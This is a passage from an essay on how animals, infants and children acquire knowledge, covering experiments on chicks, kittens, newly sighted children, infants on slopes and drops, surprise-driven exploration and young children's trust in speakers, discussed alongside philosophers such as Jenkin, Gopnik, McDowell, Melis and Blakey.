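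Experience also matters. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that jump from place to place in plain sight are worse at finding hidden ones. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compares 11 chicks raised with a solid-looking object and 12 raised with a line drawing of one, and concludes that chicks need to see surfaces to learn to recognize objects. So ordinary sights seem to help chicks develop the expectation that objects persist, although this expectation doesn't depend on seeing things disappear and return.

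Wood and colleagues suggest that some of this development happens inside the egg. Before an animal can see, waves of activity sweep across its retina, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Brain cells strengthen their connections according to the order in which they fire, so the waves could train the brain to expect continuous movement. If so, the animal acquires this expectation through a kind of learning before it encounters any objects. Trial and error doesn't describe this learning well, because the waves aren't predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

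### What a program can learn from one object

Chicks raised with a single object can also recognize new objects by shape rather than colour, which nativists have taken as evidence that shape perception is innate. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether a general-purpose learner could acquire it from the same experience. The learners were neural networks with no built-in knowledge of objects or space, trained to represent images that occur close together in time as similar. The images were 80,000 views of one rotating object, recorded by a simulated chick as it moved around its chamber.

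Before training, the networks grouped new objects by colour. Afterwards, all except the smallest grouped them by shape. When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the images, the networks failed, and most did poorly when the simulated chick kept its head still or teleported between positions. When the researchers prevented the chick from seeing the object grow and shrink as it approached and retreated, only four of ten networks learned shape, compared with nine of ten when the chick moved freely.

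This refutes the argument that nobody could learn about shape from so little experience, but it doesn't show that chicks learn in this way. The networks also had help, because Pandey and colleagues altered the training images, for example by changing their colours or turning some grey. When they trained networks on videos from people's head-mounted cameras without these changes, these still grouped objects by colour. Networks learned shape from the same videos when an artificial retina showed colour only at the centre, roughly as human eyes do. So a learner that knows nothing about shape may still have a body and a learning rule that suit the task, which is a form of inductive bias.

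### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

Pandey and colleagues' networks didn't control the simulated chick, so movement helped them only by supplying varied views. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal needs to make the movements itself. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked, pulling the carousel round, while the other rode in a small carriage. The two saw much the same things, but only the walker changed its view by its own steps.

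Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens reached out their paws as they approached a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at an approaching object. The walkers behaved normally, and the riders failed. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the riders also behaved normally.

This is strong evidence that kittens need to move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour, since the walkers had no better views than the riders. The reason is unclear. The riders may have been unable to see depth, or they may have seen it without knowing how to use it to guide their legs. Or the carousel may have taught them to ignore their eyes, because nothing they did there affected what they saw. In that case, they learned something true about the carousel and needed two days to learn that it wasn't true elsewhere.

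### Seeing for the first time

In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked Locke whether a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognize them by sight if he could suddenly see. Locke thought he would not. If Locke was wrong, people would have a link between sight and touch that is innate, or at least one they don't have to learn by seeing and touching things together.

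Held and his colleagues tested this in 2011 with five children in India aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with cataracts and one with clouded corneas, and none could see shapes before surgery. Within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye, each child examined one of a pair of large toy blocks and then tried to pick it out from the pair. They were right 98 per cent of the time when they used touch for both steps, and 92 per cent when they used sight for both. When they felt the block and then had to choose by sight, they were right 58 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

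The researchers tested three of the children again, after five days, a week and about twenty weeks, and all three had improved significantly with new blocks and no training. The results fit the trial-and-error account well, because children who couldn't match sight with touch quickly learned to do so once they could look at things and handle them. But nobody recorded how they learned, so they may not have learned by making mistakes.

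It is also uncertain whether the children could see the shapes properly at first. As *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains, the philosopher John Schwenkler objects that they could have matched blocks by sight using simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing them as solid shapes. In that case, they would have failed to match touch with sight because they weren't seeing the shapes they had felt. Success would be ambiguous too, because newly sighted people might work out the answer by explicit reasoning, as *Investigating what felt shapes look like* points out. A child who feels four corners could look for the block with four corners, even if the two senses had no innate connection.

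A later study, *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023), had a different result. The subjects were two boys in Ethiopia, aged 11 and 13, who were born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each matched a hidden wooden shape to what he saw in nine of ten trials. Someone guessing would do that well about once in a hundred attempts. The boys' success is consistent with the rapid learning in India, since they had already had several days of sight. But a third boy, who had always had one good eye, succeeded only six times, so scores from ten trials may depend on much besides sight.

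Chicks avoid some of these problems because a day in the dark doesn't harm their eyesight. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024), Versace, Freeland and Emmerson hatched chicks in darkness with wooden cubes that were either smooth or covered in metal bumps. After at least 24 hours, they put each chick in the light, where it could see both kinds but touch neither. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one of the cubes. Those raised with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of their choice time near the smooth one, and those raised with bumpy cubes spent 45 per cent near it.

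The difference between the groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it appeared within the chicks' first minute of sight. They therefore seem to have an unlearned link between touch and sight. The link may be crude, though, because they had to tell smooth from bumpy rather than a cube from a sphere. The chicks raised with bumpy cubes also showed little preference.

Chicks and newly sighted people also differ in how they connect sounds with shapes. Across many languages, people tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, found the same tendency in chicks one and three days old. According to Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language*, 80 per cent of the chicks that heard "bouba" went to the round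 shape first. One explanation is that the tendency reflects a real regularity, since round things make lower and more continuous sounds when they roll or hit the ground. But *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* reports that people who had cataracts removed late showed no such effect in the first months after surgery. Humans may need to learn the connection, or years of blindness may have weakened one that the patients were born with, and these results can't show which.

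### Ancestors who did the testing

If chicks hatch ready to expect hidden things to persist, a defender of the trial-and-error account can say that their ancestors tested this expectation. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued from about 1960 that all gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention. Many variants arise without foresight about which will succeed, the surroundings eliminate most of them, and new variants are based on the survivors. On his view, a person trying several keys in a lock goes through this process in a minute, while natural selection takes generations. He thought that sight evolved in this way as a substitute for more dangerous exploration, since an animal that can see a cliff doesn't have to risk falling to find it. In the 1990s Gary Cziko, an American educational psychologist, extended the argument to everything that fits its surroundings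 well, including the immune system and scientific theories.

On this account, ancestral chicks varied in how they reacted when their mother walked behind a bush. Those that stopped looking for her died of cold or hunger more often, so today's chicks mostly descend from the ones that kept looking. A species can learn about traps this way even if none of its members notices or understands the deaths.

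The main objection is that natural selection favours survival rather than truth. Suppose one rustle in twenty comes from a fox. A chick that freezes loses feeding time worth one point, and a chick that ignores a fox dies, losing 1,000 points. Ignoring every rustle therefore loses an average of 50 points per rustle, while freezing loses one. Selection will favour chicks that freeze at every rustle. If they freeze because they believe a fox is there, 19 out of 20 of these beliefs will be false.

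Campbell's defenders can reply that the chick needs only a habit of freezing, or the true belief that there might be a fox. They can also say that selection is more likely to favour truth when an animal uses the same expectation for many purposes. A chick that expects hidden things to persist can use this to find its mother, catch an insect or avoid a predator. A false expectation would fail in all these cases, so the best explanation of why the expectation is useful is that it is true. This argument works well for expectations about objects but less well for expectations about dangers, where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

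A second difficulty is that experience may not correct an inherited expectation. Wood and colleagues' chicks kept theirs after thousands of events that contradicted it. If hidden objects really teleported in the chicks' world, only natural selection could correct the expectation, through the deaths of many chicks. This needn't worry a reliabilist, because the expectation is reliable in the world where chicks actually live. But it is a problem for someone who values trial and error because it lets believers correct their own mistakes.

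### Can an inherited expectation supply reasons?

Jenkin (2020), in *The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition*, fits innate knowledge into the reasons account instead. Many philosophers hold that seeing something can justify a belief but can't itself be justified or unjustified. Jenkin argues that this is wrong about the core object system:

1. A mental state that rests on reasons bearing on the truth can be justified or unjustified.
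2. When an infant sees a ball, her object system receives information about its outline and movement.
3. The system also contains a stored rule that things with such an outline and movement are solid.
4. It concludes that the ball is solid, and does so because the information and the rule support that conclusion.
5. The infant's representation of the ball as solid therefore rests on reasons, so it can be justified or unjustified.

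Jenkin supports the fourth step with an experiment in which eleven-month-olds saw a ball seem to pass through a wall. They later tended to bang the ball, as if to test whether it was solid. She thinks this behaviour makes sense only if the infants had a reason to expect a solid ball. By contrast, a person who hears "crime" and thinks of punishment is following an association, and the word doesn't support any conclusion.

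An obvious objection is that infants aren't aware of the rule. Jenkin answers that adults also rely on reasons without being aware of them. An experienced pilot may choose the right landing angle because of a principle she can no longer state. In one experiment, people read "If there is a 2, there is a 4", and then "There is a 2" appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. They were quicker to recognize a 4 afterwards. When the hidden sentence was "There is a 4", they were no quicker to recognize a 2, so they seem to have drawn an inference instead of just associating the numbers. This is good evidence of unconscious reasoning in adults, but followers of McDowell can accept it, because those adults, unlike infants, could also reason about such sentences consciously.

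Jenkin also has to explain how the rule can be legitimate if it is innate. She concedes that it doesn't rest on reasons, because it comes from human evolution. She compares it to a principle of induction that people can't stop using, but we can still ask whether the conclusions they draw from it are justified. The rule might be justified by its evolutionary role, or it might support other mental states without needing justification itself. If it needs none, Jenkin's view ends the regress of justification much as foundationalism does, with something that isn't supported by further reasons.

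Campbell's account reveals a weakness in Jenkin's argument that infants respond to reasons. Jenkin says that a merely causal explanation can't account for why the system's steps match what the evidence supports, but natural selection can. Animals whose brains went from moving outlines to solid objects would have had more accurate expectations than others, so the match would have spread whether or not any animal was responding to the support as such. Jenkin could answer that being built to follow the evidence in this way is all she means by resting on reasons. She does invite readers who reserve "reason" for something more demanding to substitute "ground" or "basis".

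With that substitution, a follower of Sellars could accept most of Jenkin's description and still deny that the infant has reasons in his sense. The difference matters because it affects what can change the infant's mind. Jenkin accepts that the object system ignores most of what a person knows, and that even an expert in physics has the same core representations as a baby. She argues that a state can rest on a limited set of reasons and still be open to criticism. Her example is someone who believes that global warming is a hoax because of a television channel, although she has also accepted evidence against it. But we criticize that person because she could have taken the other evidence into account, and the object system can't do that. An adult who learns that a film of a ball passing through a wall is a trick can revise the beliefs she forms from what she sees, but not the object system's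 representation of it.

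## Infants learning from their own actions

How high a step a baby can manage depends on her own arms and legs, and it changes as she grows and again when she switches from crawling to walking. She can't work it out from an inborn expectation that things are solid, so she has to learn it by moving. Infants who are learning to move around therefore show how much a learner can find out by trial and error before she can state a reason.

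### Practice and falling

The psychologist Karen Adolph has led much of the research on how infants learn to move. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, watched infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Hedges, Adolph and colleagues (2013), in *Play, attention, and learning*, estimate that a toddler takes roughly 14,000 steps a day, which at this rate would take about six hours and include about a hundred falls. New walkers travel further and faster than practised crawlers and fall about as often, which may be why infants give up crawling even though they are good at it.

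Infants fall less as they practice walking. Marencakova, Price and colleagues (2019), in *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, found falls in five of ten home videos of new walkers and in none of ten videos of more advanced walkers. These videos are weak evidence by themselves, because the clips lasted less than a minute and the researchers sorted the infants partly by how unsteady they looked. But Adolph and Cole's much longer observations show the same trend.

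Most falls do infants little harm. An infant is short, light and slow, so her fall involves about one-eighteenth of the energy it would at an adult's size and speed. Researchers filmed 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after only 4 per cent of the falls and were playing again within seconds. They didn't walk less after a fall or avoid the place where it had happened.

A single failure seems to change very little, which is hard to explain on a simple version of the trial-and-error account. But most falls happen because the infant has weak legs or poor balance, and have little to do with where she is. If she avoided every spot where she had fallen, she would learn something false about the floor, or she would stop walking if she avoided whatever she had been doing when she fell.

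In *Walking and falling*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) again used simulated robots that practise on infants' paths, this time to test whether learners do better when their errors are lightly penalised. They varied the penalty for falling from zero to 100 times the usual number of points, then tested each robot for an hour on the path it had practised or on a new one. Over 12,500 simulations, robots trained without a penalty walked furthest. They also had the best overall scores, although the test deducted points for falls. Low penalties helped more on new paths than on familiar ones.

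The robots still learned from failure. A robot that fell reached its next destination late and earned fewer points, even when the penalty for falling was zero. The experiment suggests that extra punishment is harmful when learners have a lot to practise, but it does not suggest that they could learn without any sign of failure.

### What infants learn about slopes

In a study published in 1997, Adolph tested infants on an adjustable slope from their first weeks of crawling until they were practised walkers, with an experimenter beside them to catch them. Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008) describe the results in *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*. New crawlers plunged head first down steep slopes. Over the following weeks they learned to crawl down the slopes they could manage and to slide down or avoid the others. When they began to walk, they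 repeatedly tried to walk down impossibly steep slopes, and they needed more weeks of practice to judge slopes well. On a 36-degree slope, the same infants avoided the danger when they started on hands and knees but fell when they started on their feet, even in consecutive trials.

Adolph found a similar pattern in nine-month-olds reaching for something across a gap. When they were sitting, which they had practised for longer, they refused to lean over gaps that were too wide, but when they were crawling, they fell into gaps of the same size.

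These infants had learned what they could do in one position. They had not learned that steep slopes and wide gaps are dangerous, since that would have helped them in either position. Trial and error made their judgements accurate in the conditions they had practised in, but gave them no warning when those conditions changed. The forager who moves to a valley with a poisonous look-alike has the same problem.

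In a 2005 experiment, however, 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk avoided an apparent drop of 130 centimetres, as crawlers of the same age did. The adults in that experiment gave the infants little encouragement, whereas the adults in Adolph's studies cheered and offered toys and food. Perhaps the new walkers on her slopes saw the danger, but the adults persuaded them to ignore it.

Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues asked mothers to encourage their infants on some trials and discourage them on others. The 26 crawlers and 25 new walkers were all 12 months old and had done about the same amount of crawling. On slopes beyond their ability, the crawlers tried to crawl down on 8 per cent of trials, and the walkers tried to walk down on 67 per cent. Even when their mothers discouraged them, the walkers set off down a 50-degree slope on 48 per cent of trials. Those who had been walking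 longer tried fewer of the risky slopes. Encouragement from adults therefore can't be the main reason new walkers fall. However, the researchers had to leave out another 26 infants, mostly because they became fussy, and these may have included some of the more frightened ones.

### A mother's advice at the edge

An infant who can use another person's advice could learn without having to fall. Psychologists first studied this with the "visual cliff", a sheet of safety glass over a drop. In a 1985 experiment, 74 per cent of 12-month-old crawlers crossed an apparent drop of 30 centimetres when their mothers looked joyful, and none did when their mothers looked afraid. But *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) notes that a later experiment failed to repeat this result, because most infants stayed where they were even when their mothers looked happy.

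The glass also hides mistakes. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that 11 of the 17 infants in the fearful condition went over the edge before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass.

Karasik and her colleagues used a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres. They first found each infant's limit, the largest drop she could get down by crawling or walking on at least two out of three attempts. This took about 44 trials. Then the mothers, without toys or food, encouraged or discouraged their infants at five drops: 1 centimetre, 6 centimetres less than the infant's limit, the limit itself, 6 centimetres more than the limit, and 90 centimetres. An experimenter caught any infant who fell.

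| Group | Infants | Average practice in that posture | Average limit | Drops where advice changed how often they tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers, 12 months | 11 | 4.3 months | 12 cm | below the limit, and at it |
| New walkers, 12 months | 10 | 1.4 months | 5.4 cm | at the limit, and at 90 cm |
| Practised walkers, 18 months | 9 | 5.4 months | 16.1 cm | at the limit only |

The practised crawlers and walkers hardly ever tried to go over the two dangerous drops, whatever their mothers said. All three groups went over the 1-centimetre step even when their mothers discouraged them. The 18-month-olds followed their mothers' advice only at the limit of their ability, where they couldn't easily tell whether they would succeed. The crawlers were more cautious and also let their mothers talk them out of some safe drops.

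The new walkers tried to walk over a drop 6 centimetres beyond their limit on 55 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 64 per cent when their mothers discouraged them. At 90 centimetres, which is more than the height of an infant that age, they tried on 45 per cent of trials when encouraged and 30 per cent when discouraged. Six of the ten tried the highest drop at least once.

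The difference between 55 and 64 per cent doesn't show that a warning made the new walkers bolder, because each infant faced each drop only once or twice in each condition. Each figure therefore comes from 20 trials at most, and a single fall changes it by at least five points. The gap between new walkers and practised infants is much larger and matches what happened on the slopes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It can't be due to age, since the crawlers and new walkers were equally old. But the infants weren't randomly assigned to walk or crawl, and early walkers may differ in other ways, such as boldness.

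Experienced walkers used advice in the same selective way on slopes. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 infants aged 18 months. The steepest slope each infant could manage ranged from 12 to 40 degrees. At this limit, the infants tried to walk on 74 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27 per cent when their mothers discouraged them. On easier and steeper slopes, they ignored the advice. Nineteen infants followed this pattern and four ignored their mothers on every slope, but none followed their advice on every slope.

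Karasik and colleagues describe a further experiment in which researchers put 18-month-olds in shoes with slippery Teflon soles. The infants now took their mothers' advice on gentle slopes that they would normally have walked down whatever their mothers said, and even on flat ground. So practised infants notice that the shoes have changed what they can do and listen to their mothers again, rather than relying on a fixed idea of which slopes are safe.

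### Why practice makes advice useful

These results suggest that an infant can make good use of advice only after she has learned from experience where she is likely to fail. To see how this could work, suppose her mother is three times as likely to say "come on" when a slope is safe for the infant as when it is unsafe, and three times as likely to say "no" when it is unsafe as when it is safe. Encouragement should then triple the odds the infant already gave the slope of being safe, and discouragement should cut them to a third.

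| Her own estimate that the slope is safe | After "come on" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 99 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |

An infant who follows this rule will change her mind only where she was unsure, as the 18-month-olds seemed to do. She doesn't need to think about being unsure, because the rule is the same in every case. A new walker could follow the same rule, but if she is 98 per cent sure that she can walk down anything, her mother's warning will barely affect her. Her mistake would be overconfidence rather than how she uses the warning.

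Karasik and colleagues found that infants in all three groups hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them. This fits this explanation, since the new walkers had apparently taken in the warning before they stepped over the edge. However, advice affected the new walkers at their limit and at 90 centimetres but not at the drop in between. That may be due to chance in a small sample, or new walkers may not combine the two kinds of information as smoothly as the calculation assumes.

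The mothers' advice in these experiments was not informative, because the researchers had told them to ignore the steepness of the slope. When 18 judges watched videos of the mothers and guessed how risky each slope was, they were right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. An infant who followed her mother's advice on a slope at the limit of her ability was therefore no more likely to be right for doing so. Her habit of listening may still be reliable at home, where mothers look at the stairs before giving advice.

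The 18-month-olds also draw on what other people do. ASU News' *Infants integrate firsthand and social experiences* (2020) describes an experiment in which infants of that age could pull a rope to bring a box across a table. Both their own experience and the experimenter's influenced how hard they tried and whether they asked for help.

### Whether an infant's choice shows a belief

An infant who walks over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop may falsely believe that she can get down, or she may expect to fall and not mind, particularly if somebody catches her every time. Karasik and colleagues argue against the second explanation, noting that falls decrease over weeks of practice and that infants become upset if they fall often. Adolph's 1997 study also found that infants became more cautious over many trials, so they had not learned to depend on being rescued.

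Infants who keep falling may still have learned what will happen. In *Learning from falling* (Joh and Adolph, 2006), children aged 15 to 39 months walked towards a pit of soft foam marked with distinctive colours and patterns. In every age group most children needed several falls before they avoided it, although more of the older ones learned after a single fall, as adults do. Researchers also tested younger infants on a foam pit repeatedly between the ages of 10½ and 15 months. Some fell in again and again, yet behaved differently at the pit than on solid ground. These infants seem to have learned what would happen and treated the fall as harmless.

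The infants who avoided the 36-degree slope when crawling but fell down it when walking are better evidence of a mistaken expectation, because a fall would have been unpleasant either way. Even they may have been so keen to walk that they accepted the fall. Adolph and colleagues mention new walkers who crawled to the edge, where they could have slid down safely, and then stood up and fell.

The practised infants are easier to credit with something like a belief. When the 18-month-olds wouldn't walk over a drop, they often sat down and scooted over the edge or backed down feet first. They used such methods on 48 per cent of all trials, and no mother had suggested them. On the dangerous drops they usually slid down if their mothers said "come on" and more often stayed where they were if their mothers said "no". So an infant's expectation that walking would fail kept her from walking and, together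 with what her mother wanted, led her to choose another way down, whereas Brandom's parrot makes no such choice when it squawks "red".

If this is a belief, it is probably about what the infant can do from where she stands, not about slopes in general. These experiments don't show her thinking about her evidence as evidence. In Melis and Blakey's terms, her response is unreflective, although it is sensitive to her mother's voice, her shoes and what she feels underfoot.

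### Exploring what is surprising or unclear

Infants fall mostly by accident, but they choose what to play with, and some of what they learn depends on handling things. Hedges, Adolph and colleagues report that infants who can sit without support are better at perceiving the whole shape of an object they have seen only from the front. Sitting frees an infant's hands, so she can turn an object over while she looks at it. Infants who can't yet sit also turn objects, but often without looking. The infant's own action matters here, as it did for the kittens that walked, but she isn't correcting a failure.

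Psychologists have also tested whether infants look for evidence when something violates their expectations. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 110 infants aged 11 months events that were either ordinary or apparently impossible. In one apparently impossible event, an experimenter hid a ball behind the left of two screens, then lifted both to reveal it behind the right one. Infants learned more about an object after it had seemed to do something impossible. They also preferred to explore it, whereas infants who had seen an ordinary event mostly turned to a new toy.

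The infants handled the object differently depending on what they had seen. Those who had seen a ball seem to pass through a wall banged it, which is the example Jenkin cites, and those who had seen a toy stay up without support tended to drop it. In Smithsonian Magazine, Stahl called this "hypothesis testing, like scientists do all the time".

Perez and Feigenson (2022) asked whether impossible events just excite infants and make them more active. Infants who had seen something that explained the event no longer preferred the surprising toy. They had still seen the surprising event, so this is good evidence that the infants were not just excited. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) extended the effect to older children, who learned new words better after a surprising event. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* lists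 further studies up to 2025, including one on infants who see people behave unexpectedly.

All of these come from Feigenson's laboratory. Sim and Xu provide independent support in a 2017 experiment that Perez and Feigenson describe. They showed 13-month-olds two boxes of balls in many colours. An experimenter appeared to draw balls at random from each box, taking several colours from one but only a single colour from the other. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the box that had produced the single colour, which was the unlikely result. So events that are unlikely but possible can also attract infants. But the experiment didn't test whether infants choose an action that fits the particular surprise, and that is the result that makes banging and dropping look like tests.

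Children also explore when nothing strange has happened but the evidence leaves a question open. In 2007 the psychologists Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschool children a box with two levers. Some children saw both levers go down together and two toys pop up at once, so they couldn't tell which lever controlled which toy. Others saw evidence that made this clear. All of them could then play with the same box or a new one. Children who knew how the first box worked mostly preferred the new one, but those who had seen the ambiguous evidence spent more time on the old one, which a simple preference for new things can't explain.

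### The child as scientist

The American psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks children learn about the world much as scientists do. On her view, which she calls the "theory theory", children hold a series of theories about what causes what and revise them in light of evidence. Gopnik (2004), in *Finding our inner scientist*, describes three-month-old babies who discover that kicking moves a mobile tied to one leg, and who try different movements to see what happens.

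Her best example of a test is a toy that Schulz designed for four-year-olds. It has two gears, A and B, on top of a box, and both turn when someone flips a switch. The children know that one gear makes the other move, but not which. They can find out in two steps:

1. Take off gear A and flip the switch. If B still turns, A isn't what makes B move.
2. Put A back, take off B and flip the switch. If A stays still, B is what makes A move.

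The children quickly did the right combination of actions when left alone with the toy. They could also solve the problem by watching an adult do it.

Gopnik also describes an experiment in which failed predictions changed what children believed. Three-year-olds who discover that a sweet box contains pencils usually say that other people would expect pencils too. She and Virginia Slaughter repeatedly showed such children that people who see only the closed box say there are sweets inside. A month later, these children were more likely than others to understand that people can have false beliefs. This supports the trial-and-error account more directly than most work on play, because the experimenters contradicted the children's predictions and then checked what the children believed.

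One can object that exploring something doesn't amount to testing a hypothesis. A person who tests a hypothesis has at least two possible answers in mind, does something that would turn out differently depending on which is true, and changes her belief to fit the result. An infant who bangs a toy does something that could show whether it is solid. But Stahl and Feigenson recorded what the infants did with the toys, not whether a solid thump changed what they expected next. Seeing a toy hit a wall might simply make an infant think of hitting, and seeing one in mid-air might make her think of falling. She would then choose a suitable action without having any question in mind.

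A learner could also get most of the benefit by following a cruder rule, such as "keep playing with whatever you can't predict". That rule would lead infants to the toy that passed through the wall, the box that gave only one colour, and the levers that went down together. It would also account for why the infants who had seen an explanation lost interest. Because the rule produces useful evidence, it is enough for a defender of the trial-and-error account.

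Trial and error explains the gear toy less well, because a child has to remove the right gears and combine the results to reach the answer. But with only two gears and a switch, a child who tries everything will soon do the right things by accident. She can then say which gear moves the other, which is the evidence that she understands what she has done.

Gopnik can accept much of this, because she doesn't claim that children reason consciously. She compares their learning to vision, in which the brain works out the shapes of objects from the images in the two eyes, using assumptions about light and space that nobody has to think about. On this reading, an infant can respond to evidence correctly without knowing that it is evidence, and "testing" describes what her actions achieve. This makes the infant less like a scientist than the slogan suggests, at least for followers of Sellars, who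 care whether she can say what supports her conclusion.

The difference matters when the assumptions are wrong. Gopnik suspects that children and adults make many of their mistakes by relying on an assumption that doesn't fit the circumstances, such as that the cases they have seen are typical. Scientists take courses in statistics and experimental design to learn to state and check such assumptions. A four-year-old who has worked out how the gears work has assumed that nothing else changed when she took one off, and she will usually be right.

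## When children and chimpanzees respond to reasons

A four-year-old who has worked out how two gears turn can rarely explain why her conclusion is a good one. According to Melis and Blakey, children struggle to justify their beliefs until they are about five or six, and a younger child may not understand an adult who asks why she thinks her toy is in the red box. But if she opens the box and finds it empty, she changes her mind at once. Philosophers disagree about whether this change of mind is already rational or whether she becomes rational only when she can think about her reasons.

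### Whether reflection transforms the mind

McDowell, Brandom and Korsgaard, who tie rational belief to the capacity for reflection, conclude that the beliefs of toddlers and dogs are rational only in a loose sense, however well they fit the evidence. They also think reflection changes the whole mind instead of just adding a skill to it. McDowell thinks it changes even perception, so that when a woman and a dog look at the same red berry, the woman's experience already has a form that she can put into words and reason from, and the dog's doesn't.

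They defend this view by pointing out that a creature without reflection can't see that its beliefs are the right ones to hold, even if they nearly always are. Melis and Blakey reply that every adult who reflects was once an infant who couldn't, so anyone who believes in a transformation should explain how it happens. McDowell's appeal to language only begins to explain this, because children talk for years before they can defend what they say. Melis and Blakey propose a continuous path from adjusting beliefs to assessing evidence.

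### From corrected beliefs to a distrusted speaker

Suppose that a three-year-old has an uncle who keeps telling her where things are:

1. He says that her ball is under the bed, and she believes him.
2. She looks under the bed, sees no ball and drops the belief. She doesn't need to think about evidence to do this.
3. The same thing happens with her teddy and then with her shoes.
4. She notices that all these false beliefs came from her uncle, and she concludes that he is unreliable.
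5. He tells her that her crayons are in the kitchen. She doesn't believe him, although she has no sign that the crayons are anywhere else.

Melis and Blakey argue that the first four steps require only the ability to respond to evidence and to generalize. In the last step, the girl picks out what her uncle says as evidence and judges that it is probably misleading, which are the two marks of reflection. She does this by repeating a procedure she already has. Her corrected beliefs about the ball, the teddy and the shoes were responses to evidence, and they now serve as evidence for a belief about her uncle. Melis and Blakey think she may later notice that other people form beliefs as she does, and that their beliefs can differ from hers. She can then start to understand what a belief is, and eventually to think "I believe this because of that".

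Melis and Blakey consider two objections. The first is that evidence is always evidence for believing something. "My uncle is unreliable" would then be short for "my uncle is a poor source of evidence for believing things", and only someone who already has the concept of belief could think it. They accept that fully understanding the thought requires that concept, but argue that people acquire concepts gradually. A child can call several glasses "glass" before she knows that people drink from them or how they differ from cups. Similarly, she can group the things her uncle says, and judge them negatively, before she can explain what evidence is.

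The second objection is that these steps may just be stages of the transformation, and the girl may become rational only at the end. Melis and Blakey reply that a child's abilities change a great deal between learning arithmetic at seven and calculus at eighteen, and nobody concludes that she has acquired a different kind of mind. Unless mind and body are separate substances, some mechanism in the child must make reflection possible. If that mechanism consists of abilities she already had, reflection isn't a new kind of thing.

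### Keeping a tally of a speaker's errors

The second reply succeeds only if the earlier abilities produce the last step. But a learner could distrust the uncle without assessing any evidence. Suppose a simple program keeps a tally for each speaker. It starts by giving each statement a 75 per cent chance of being true, as if the speaker had made four statements and been right about three. The uncle then makes three false statements, which brings his tally to three right out of seven, so the program gives his remark about the crayons a 43 per cent chance. It has corrected its beliefs, generalized about a source and discounted what the source said next. Barrett's King Croesus does something similar when he reinforces the oracles that answer correctly.

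Melis and Blakey could say that the program reflects in a basic way, but then reflection would be so easy to achieve that McDowell would have no reason to care about it. They instead say that the girl, unlike the program, consciously evaluates what her uncle says, but nothing in the first four steps explains why she would do so consciously. Their account explains how a child can come to discount a bad source, but only assumes that she thinks of what the source says as evidence when she does so.

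A child who discounts bad sources will have more true beliefs whether or not she reflects, so this gap matters more for the dispute about rationality than for how beliefs come to be true. The gap also suggests a better test. Suppose that before the girl grew suspicious of her uncle, he had told her there were biscuits in the cupboard, and she had believed him and never checked. If she now begins to doubt that too, she must have kept track of where the belief came from. The program's tally affects only new statements, so it would not change what the program had already stored about the biscuits.

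### Whom young children believe

Psychologists have mostly tested whether children discount new statements. Melis and Blakey describe the best-known experiment, which Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris published in 2004. Children aged three and four watched two adults name familiar objects. One adult was always right and the other always wrong, for example calling a shoe a ball. Both age groups did better than chance at saying which adult had been wrong. Each adult then gave a different name, such as "mido" or "toma", to an object the children had never seen, and many of the children accepted the name from the adult who had been right.

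Other researchers found the same pattern when they didn't ask the children which adult had been wrong, when the adults differed less in accuracy, and when they tested the children a week later. The preference is therefore well established, but the tally could produce it. Melis and Blakey acknowledge that a vaguer dislike of the adult who says odd things could also produce it.

Celeste Kidd and her colleagues taught children in one situation and tested them in another. An experimenter promised children aged three to five something attractive, such as new crayons, and either brought it or didn't. She then offered each child one marshmallow now or two after a wait. Children whose experimenter had kept her promise waited 12 minutes on average, and the others waited three. The children who gave up early may have been sensible rather than impatient, since it makes little sense to wait for a marshmallow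 that will probably never come. But each child met only one kind of experimenter, and a child who had just been disappointed might be less willing to wait for anyone.

Blakey and colleagues tested how two-year-olds, dogs and pigs learn whom to trust. The 36 children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs watched a person indicate which of two screens hid a reward. One person was always right and the other was right half the time. Each person used three signals in turn: crouching, lifting something and making a sound. A subject that had only learned to distrust the unreliable person's crouching would trust that person again when the signal changed, but one that had learned to distrust the person would not.

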